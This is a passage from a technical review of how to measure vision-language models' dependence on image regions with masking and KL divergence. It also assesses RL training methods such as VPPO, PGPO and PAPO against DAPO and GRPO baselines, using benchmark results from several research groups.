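|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

Blacking out only the object's pixels leaves a silhouette, and a black shape at the end of a person's arm may still look like a baseball glove. The box removes the silhouette and some of the surroundings, and the replacement also gives the model a reason to answer no. Lan and colleagues attribute the remaining yes answers mainly to the rest of the scene. Some of these answers could be correct, though, if the edit missed a second object of the same kind.

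In their whole-image tests, randomly dropping 75% of the image tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% for two of the models, including LLaVA-1.5. But blacking out a single box lowered the rate of yes answers by 15 to 49 percentage points across seven models. So a random mask, like Huang and colleagues' black patches, can cover much of an image without revealing the model's dependence on one object.

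Lan and colleagues point out another limitation of dropping tokens. The visual encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens may still contain traces of the dropped ones. *Evidence-RL* also makes its changes after the encoder, so it may underestimate how much a response depends on a region. Masking the pixels prevents this, but it brings back the problem of the black box.

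Lan and colleagues also looked at the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no", which shrank with every edit, even when the answer stayed the same. For example, if the difference falls from 6 to 2, the probability of "yes" falls from 0.998 to 0.88 and the KL divergence is 0.11 nats, but the model still answers yes. Comparing distributions can therefore detect dependence on the image that comparing answers would miss.

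A black box can be a better test than a natural-looking edit. On a subset of the X-ray questions, the overlap with the experts' areas fell from 45.6% to 41.1% when Xiong and colleagues replaced their black boxes with realistic healthy tissue, and to 32.2% when they painted in signs of a different disease. They had used the same image editor to choose the test cases, which should have favoured the realistic edits. An editor may leave some of the evidence in place or introduce new evidence, whereas a black box at least removes everything inside it.

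### A table of tokens and regions

Region masks and the visual dependency score combine easily. Keep the response fixed, hide one region at a time, and compute the KL divergence at every position:

$$S_{t,k}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t\,\|\,q^{(k)}_t\big)$$

where $q^{(k)}_t$ is the next-token distribution with region $k$ hidden. Each pass fills one column of a table that has a row for every token. Xiong and colleagues' method already produces a table like this, with drops in log probability instead of KL divergences. In one of their examples, the early words of a response depended on the lungs and the later, more specific ones on the heart.

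Suppose a diagram shows a triangle in which two sides carry matching tick marks and are both labelled 10, and the angle between them is labelled 50°. The model writes, "The triangle is isosceles. AB is 10, and the angle at A is 50°, so half of it is 25°." With invented probabilities, the table could look like this, in nats:

| Token | Angle label hidden | Length labels hidden | Tick marks hidden | Length labels and tick marks hidden | Whole diagram hidden |
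|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| isosceles | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 2.65 | 0.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 50 | 2.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.10 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rows for "10" and "50" show which label each number came from, which a whole-image score can't show. The row for "25" is empty because the model can get 25 by halving the 50 already written in the text.

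"Isosceles" is the difficult case because the tick marks and the length labels both show that two sides are equal. Hiding either one lowers the probability of the word only from 0.95 to 0.93, but hiding both lowers it to 0.15. If you hid one region at a time, you would conclude that the word didn't depend on any of them. You can spot this mistake because the whole-image score is high while every single-region score is close to zero.

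The interaction is the score with both regions hidden minus the two single-region scores. For "isosceles", it is about 1.6 nats. As in the letter-reading task, either source can replace the other. The interaction can also be negative. Suppose the model adds two labels, 8 and 9, and writes "17". If hiding either label, or both, lowers the probability of "17" from 0.95 to 0.10, each of the three scores is 1.99 nats and the interaction is −1.99. The model needs both labels, so adding the two columns would count the same effect twice. The columns of the table are therefore not shares of the whole-image score.

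Testing every combination of regions soon becomes impractical. Masking 11 regions one at a time takes 11 passes, but there are 55 pairs and 2,047 possible combinations. Xiong and colleagues tested only four pairs, such as both lungs together, for a total of 15 passes. Their method took 1.65 seconds per image, compared with about half a second for most methods based on attention or gradients. That is acceptable for analysing finished responses, but in training, where one masked pass adds about 10% to the time, 15 would add roughly 150%.

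Pairs were worth testing because, when experts had marked evidence in both lungs, the method found both in 87.8% of cases, compared with 57.6% for GradCAM, a gradient-based heat map. But when the method selected both lungs, it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Larger masks tend to cause larger drops, so choosing the largest drop probably favours pairs over single regions.

One way to find redundant evidence with less compute is to reverse the mask, hiding everything except one region. If "isosceles" keeps its high probability when only the tick marks are visible, they are sufficient evidence for it, even though they aren't necessary. This needs one more pass per region, but an almost entirely black image may make the model's predictions less reliable.

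Another option is to hide a random half of the regions many times and compare the average score when each region is visible with the average when it is hidden. In the triangle example, when the tick marks are hidden, the length labels are also hidden half the time, so the average score is about 0.81 nats. When the tick marks are visible, it is close to zero. The tick marks therefore get credit that they would not get if they were the only region hidden. RISE, an existing method, works this way, but it did poorly in Xiong and colleagues' comparison, with an overlap of 19.2% against 54.3% for their own method. They ran RISE with 64 random masks over 784 small patches, which is probably too few masks to separate the patches' effects. With a dozen named regions, 64 masks would be much more informative.

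The regions can also be as small as a single image token. Oh and Lee made a heat map for each word by removing image tokens one at a time and measuring the change in the word's log probability. For words that named the cause of an accident, such as "car", the maps from Qwen2.5-VL-3B overlapped the actual object by only about 15–18%. Small regions make redundancy worse, because neighbouring tokens often show the same object.

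Each pass scores every token at once, so leaving tokens out of the table doesn't save any passes. Running the whole-image mask first and skipping the responses where no token scores high does save time. The remaining responses need the exact KL divergence, because the one-token estimate is too noisy for individual cells. A 300-token response with 15 masks has 4,500 cells, and some will be high only because the prediction there is unstable. Running the same number of masks over irrelevant parts of the image shows how high the largest cells get by chance.

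## Training models on high-scoring tokens

Huang and colleagues developed the visual dependency score to choose which tokens a model should learn from, so much of the evidence for the score is the accuracy of models trained with it. Higher accuracy can show that the score is useful in training, but it is weaker evidence that the score identifies tokens that depend on the image, because a model may improve for reasons that have little to do with the image.

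### How a reward reaches each token

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several responses to the same question and a program checks each final answer. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, compares each response's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

The result is called the advantage. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight responses are correct, those two have an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. Training then maximises the average over tokens of

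$$\min\big(\rho_t A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. This raises the probability of tokens in good responses and lowers it in bad ones. The clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, before the model writes new responses.

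DAPO, the main baseline in these experiments, refines GRPO. It skips questions where the responses are all correct or all wrong, since every response then has zero advantage, and it lets token probabilities rise a little further than they can fall.

### VPPO and PGPO

Huang and colleagues' method, VPPO (Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization), replaces the shared advantage with

$$A_{i,t}=m_{i,t}\,\alpha_i\,A_i$$

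The filter $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for the top 40% of tokens in the response and 0 for the rest. The multiplier $\alpha_i$, described earlier, rises with the response's average score.

A token's score affects how strongly it is rewarded or penalized, but the final answer determines which. Suppose a model correctly reads "50" from a diagram, then halves it and writes "26". The answer is wrong, so the advantage is negative. The correct "50" is penalized heavily because it scores high. The incorrect "26" probably scores low, because the arithmetic error has nothing to do with the diagram, so it may not be penalized. If the response has a high average score, $\alpha_i$ further increases the penalty on "50".

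Comparing several responses partly corrects this. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all eight responses contain "50" at the same point, the updates to its probability roughly cancel. If some responses misread the label as "60" and all of them reach wrong answers, training lowers the probability of "60". The model can therefore learn to read the label better, but it learns this from right and wrong answers, while the score only concentrates the learning on places where such readings are likely to occur.

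PGPO (Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization), from Ye and colleagues, multiplies the advantage by the gradual weight described earlier. The weights run from 0 to 3 before a final rescaling makes them average one. That rescaling can make the method much less gradual than the 0 to 3 range suggests. For example, if 290 tokens in a 300-token response end up with a weight of 0.3, the other ten must average 21.3.

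### Random and entropy controls

VPPO's most useful experiment compares different ways of choosing tokens. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K, a collection of about 39,000 multimodal reasoning problems, and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks:

| Tokens that contribute to the update | Weighting of whole responses | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All (DAPO) | No | 55.0 |
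| Random 40% | No | 54.8 |
| 20% with the highest entropy | No | 56.0 |
| 40% with the highest entropy | No | 55.7 |
| 40% with the highest visual dependency | No | 57.1 |
| All | Yes | 56.3 |
| 40% with the highest visual dependency | Yes | 57.5 |

The random control rules out the explanation that training on any smaller set of tokens helps, and the entropy control rules out the explanation that the score helps only because it finds places where the model is uncertain. Selecting tokens by visual dependency scores 1.1 points higher than the best entropy setting, and 1.4 points higher than selecting by entropy when both keep 40% of tokens.

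The near-tie between random selection and DAPO is slightly misleading because random selection lost 5.3 points on one benchmark, MMK12, but did better than DAPO on six of the other seven. Without MMK12, the averages are 51.1% for DAPO, 51.6% for random selection and 53.7% for selection by visual dependency. Training on fewer tokens may therefore help a little on most benchmarks, but choosing them by visual dependency adds about two points more.

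Huang and colleagues give no error bars, so we can only guess roughly from their other experiments how much accuracy would vary between repeated runs. Training the full method with 8, 12 and 16 responses per question gave accuracies of 57.5%, 57.4% and 57.7%, and four cut-offs for entropy gave between 55.3% and 56.0%. If repeated runs vary by a similar amount, the 2.3-point gap between random and visual tokens is probably real, but the 0.4 points that the response weighting adds to the filter could easily be chance.

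VPPO's extra training time doesn't explain the gain either, because DAPO stayed at 55.0% when Huang and colleagues trained it for just as long. VPPO also improved on plain GRPO, from 53.1% to 54.8%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the full method raised DAPO's average from 63.5% to 64.6%, less than half the gain at 7 billion. They ran no random or entropy controls at 32 billion, so it is unclear how much of that gain comes from choosing visual tokens.

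### Results from other groups

Other groups have retrained VPPO as a baseline for their own methods and got weaker results. The averages below use different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Model size | Baseline (%) | VPPO (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 7B | 55.0 (DAPO) | 57.5 | 2.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | 32B | 63.5 (DAPO) | 64.6 | 1.1 |
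| Ye and colleagues | 3B | 43.84 (DAPO) | 45.31 | 1.47 |
| Ye and colleagues | 7B | 52.69 (DAPO) | 54.08 | 1.39 |
| Cho and colleagues | 3B | 35.20 (GRPO) | 35.38 | 0.18 |
| Cho and colleagues | 7B | 41.98 (GRPO) | 42.01 | 0.03 |

Ye and colleagues used the same training problems as Huang and colleagues, but sampled five responses per question instead of eight and based a tenth of the reward on correct formatting. Their method, PGPO, reached 46.00% with the 3B model and 54.70% with the 7B model, about 0.6 to 0.7 points above VPPO.

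In their comparison with DAPO at 7B, DAPO's accuracy collapsed near the end of training, so they used its best checkpoint from before the collapse, at step 190 of 202. They say VPPO's entropy penalty, which discourages the model from spreading its probability over many tokens, is a way to prevent such collapses, but they apparently trained DAPO without one. Huang and colleagues used the same penalty for both methods and found that removing it lowered DAPO's average from 55.0% to 49.0%. Some of VPPO's advantage in the rerun could therefore come from the penalty rather than the choice of tokens.

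Cho and colleagues found almost no benefit from VPPO, but their training was much shorter than that of Huang and colleagues. They made 16 updates using only the 2,101 training problems in Geometry3K, while the batch sizes that Huang and colleagues report imply about 200 rounds of sampling with three updates each. Cho and colleagues also trained small added matrices (LoRA) instead of the model's own weights.

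Short training produces small gains, which leaves little for a better choice of tokens to improve. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, DAPO raised the model's average by 16.7 points and VPPO added another 2.5, or 15% of DAPO's gain. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, GRPO gained only 1.59 points at 3B and 1.05 at 7B. Another 15% would have put VPPO 0.24 and 0.16 points ahead of GRPO. The actual differences, 0.18 and 0.03, are so close to this that the experiment barely counts as a failed replication. On the 601 Geometry3K test problems, VPPO's 7B model solved two fewer than GRPO's.

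However, Cho and colleagues' own method, MSPO (Module-Specific Policy Optimization), made a visible difference in 16 updates. It averaged 37.21% at 3B and 44.03% at 7B, about two points above GRPO. MSPO trains the part of the model that encodes images on separate questions about what the diagram shows, and trains the rest with GRPO. The answers to those questions show whether the model read the diagram correctly, which is information VPPO doesn't have. Using VPPO instead of GRPO for the rest of the 3B model lowered the average from 37.21% to 35.93%. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that concentrating on high-scoring tokens doesn't always help.

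Differences in scores between research groups can be larger than any of these effects. Four groups trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DAPO on ViRL39K and tested it on Geometry3K. Huang and colleagues report 41.5%, Ye and colleagues 41.47%, Zhang and Liao 43.11%, and Tang and colleagues 35.92%. Zhang and Liao also report 47.59% for VPPO and 44.97% for DAPO over seven benchmarks. This doesn't clearly replicate VPPO's advantage, because their VPPO model appears to be the published one, while they trained DAPO themselves with 16 responses per question. The gap may partly reflect the different training settings.

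Choosing settings by benchmark accuracy can also inflate a method's advantage. Huang and colleagues chose the 40% share this way, although they also tuned the entropy penalty for DAPO. Ye and colleagues tried six combinations of threshold and maximum weight on the 3B model, and MathVerse accuracy ranged from 56.11% to 62.06%. Two combinations scored below DAPO's 58.76%. Choosing the settings on separate problems, then repeating the training with several random seeds, would make the comparison fairer.

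VPPO beat its baseline in every row of the table, but the gains were clear only after substantial training. The score most likely provides a useful but modest training signal, probably adding one to three points for models of this size.

### What a good filter can show

Better accuracy does not show that each selected token depended on the image. Most of the tokens that a 40% rule keeps may score close to zero, as Cho and colleagues' sample suggested.

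VPPO's gain may have little to do with the few tokens that score high. When Huang and colleagues combined the gradual token weighting described earlier with whole-response weighting, the model averaged 56.2%, about the same as the 56.3% from whole-response weighting alone. If scores are as concentrated as in Cho and colleagues' sample, the gradual version gives nearly every token a weight of about 0.4 and the top few a weight close to 1. In that case, giving the top tokens more than twice the weight of the others had no visible benefit, whereas removing the lowest-scoring 60% of tokens improved results.

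PGPO's ablations support the same conclusion. On MathVerse, a version that only lowers the weights of low-scoring tokens reached 60.34%, and a version that only raises the weights of high-scoring tokens reached 59.04%. Ye and colleagues conclude that suppressing irrelevant tokens matters more. But both versions probably kept the final rescaling, so each would raise some weights and lower others. The main difference is that the first can reduce a low-scoring token's weight to zero, while the second leaves it at least a third of the highest weight.

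A filter might also help by making the updates less noisy. Huang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the variance of the gradient, the quantity that determines each update:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{VPPO}})\approx k\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2]\,\mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{GRPO}})$$

where $k$ is the share of tokens kept. With $k=0.4$ and $\alpha$ close to one, the variance falls by about 60%. The derivation assumes that the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated and about equally large, so dropping 60% of them removes 60% of the variance. It never uses the fact that the remaining tokens have high scores, so the formula predicts the same reduction for random tokens, which did not improve average accuracy.

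Lower variance isn't enough because a filter also removes some of the useful signal. Let $f$ be the share of the average update that comes from the tokens kept. Under the same assumptions, the filter changes the ratio of squared signal to variance by a factor of

$$\frac{f^2}{k}$$

Random selection keeps 40% of the signal, so the factor is $0.4^2/0.4=0.4$, and the updates become less reliable. They become more reliable only if the 40% of tokens kept carry more than $\sqrt{0.4}$, or 63%, of the signal. The high-scoring tokens may well carry that much, which would explain why training on them works better than training on random ones. But they could carry a lot of useful signal without each one depending on the image.

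The same reasoning casts doubt on Ye and colleagues' claim that PGPO reduces variance. They assume in their proof that high-scoring tokens keep weights of about one, but the weights must average one, so if most tokens have weights below one, the rest must have weights above it. In the example with weights of 0.3 and 21.3, the average squared weight is about 15. If the tokens' gradients were equally large and uncorrelated, the variance would be about 15 times what it is with uniform weights. PGPO may still stabilise training, as Ye and colleagues observed, but their proof does not explain why.

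Another possible explanation is that the visual filter removes many positions where the model is uncertain only about wording, such as whether to write "Since" or "Because". Training on these positions could change the model's style without improving its mathematics. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the entropy filter concentrates on uncertain positions like these and also beats DAPO.

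To test whether visual dependency itself matters, you could pair each high-scoring token with a low-scoring one of the same word type, at a similar position and with a similar probability, then train one model on each set. If the model trained on high-scoring tokens still did better, differences in grammar, position or confidence would be unlikely to explain it. That result would still apply only to the set as a whole, so Cho and colleagues' test with altered written facts is better evidence about what the highest-scoring tokens express.

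If the filter improves perception generally, it should also help with ordinary pictures, but the evidence is mixed. On two benchmarks of general visual questions, VPPO averaged 65.9% and DAPO 65.4%. PGPO's 3B model scored 0.7 to 2.0 points higher than DAPO on three such benchmarks.

### Maximising the divergence itself

VPPO and PGPO use the score to distribute credit, but neither directly rewards the model for a higher score. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), published three months before VPPO, introduced a method that does. The method, PAPO, adds three terms to the usual objective:

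$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PAPO}}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{DAPO}}+\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}})-\eta_1 H(\pi_\theta)-\eta_2 H(\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's prediction with the original image, $\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}$ is its prediction with the masked image, and $H$ is entropy. The first added term rewards the model when these predictions differ, on the idea that a model that uses the image should predict differently without it. The other two terms penalise uncertainty.

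The difficulty is that the same weights produce both predictions, so the model can raise the divergence by changing either one. Suppose a diagram shows a 50° label and "50" competes with a single alternative:

| Model | Probability of "50" with the diagram | Probability of "50" with the mask | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.76 |
| Reads the label more reliably | 0.99 | 0.10 | 2.22 |
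| Makes a worse guess without the label | 0.90 | 0.001 | 5.89 |

If the masked prediction stayed the same, even perfect reading could raise the divergence only to $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. Making the masked prediction worse can raise it without limit. The correctness reward encourages good answers with the original image, but no reward in this objective depends on whether the masked predictions are sensible.

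The model could also learn to react to the mask. If it put 95% of its probability on comments about a damaged image in response, every position would score about 3.0 nats, including the word "the". That is more than 30 times the average score in Huang and colleagues' sample, even though the model would read normal images the same way as before.

In an extreme case, the masked predictions would become nonsense. If the model spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens whenever it received a masked image, any word it was sure of with the original image would score 11.5 nats. Because the same weights produce both predictions, the nonsense could easily spread to normal responses. Ye and colleagues present the entropy penalties in PAPO and VPPO as remedies for training collapse, in which accuracy drops sharply and entropy rises. When Huang and colleagues trained DAPO without an entropy penalty,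 it collapsed in this way, and the model began to write strings of unrelated words and symbols. DAPO has no divergence term, so collapse can happen without one, but maximising the divergence adds another incentive towards it.

PAPO's penalty on masked entropy discourages the even spread. In the 100,000-token example, the masked entropy is also 11.5 nats, so the penalty cancels the reward if $\eta_2$ is at least as large as $\gamma$. But the penalty doesn't prevent the bad guess in the table. When the probability of "50" with the mask falls from 0.10 to 0.001, the model becomes more certain of the wrong alternative, and the masked entropy drops from 0.33 to 0.01 nats. This change increases the divergence reward and reduces the entropy penalty.

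None of this proves that PAPO models raise their scores in these ways. The accuracy results are mixed. In Ye and colleagues' rerun, PAPO beat DAPO by 1.35 points at 3B and 0.89 at 7B. In Cho and colleagues' short runs, it was slightly better than GRPO at 3B but almost a point worse at 7B.

Tang and colleagues object to a different part of the approach, which is that it pushes the predictions apart for every image. As they found, about a third of the answers that were correct with the original image stayed correct with a black one, so the model does not always need the image. Their method, SIVA-RL, lets the model answer with both the original and the altered image and compares the rewards. If the reward drops a lot, training pushes the predictions apart, but only until an estimate of the divergence, $D$, reaches a set margin:

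$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{apart}}=\max(0,\;m_{\text{apart}}-D)$$

If the reward hardly changes, a second loss keeps the predictions close together. Unclear cases receive little or no weight. Training a 3B model with GRPO gave an average accuracy over nine benchmarks of 47.92% without altered images, 52.64% with only the loss that pushes predictions apart, and 53.89% with both losses. If the gain from adding the second loss is real, a larger divergence is not always better, even for accuracy.

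The margin prevents unlimited growth, but it doesn't ensure that the model reads the image better. SIVA-RL treats the prediction with the original image as fixed when it calculates these losses, so they directly change only the prediction with the altered image. Any improvement on normal images has to come through the shared weights.

A rising score is also ambiguous when the objective doesn't reward it directly. Ye and colleagues found that the average score rose along with accuracy during PGPO training, and they concluded that the model's visual perception was improving. It may have been, but greater confidence would also raise the score. If the probability of "50" rises from 0.6 to 0.9 with the diagram and stays at 0.1 without it, the score rises from 0.75 to 1.76 nats, although "50" was already the model's first choice with the diagram.

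Taking the masked predictions from the original model both times can make scores comparable before and after training. The bad guess in the table would then leave the score at 1.76 nats instead of raising it to 5.89. This still wouldn't distinguish a correct reading from a confident mistake, so you would also need to ask the model what the image shows and check its answers. Cho and colleagues did this with 943 questions about Geometry3K diagrams, sampling 12 answers to each. After training, the PAPO model answered 61.1% correctly, compared with 62.6% for MSPO, which rewards correct readings directly.
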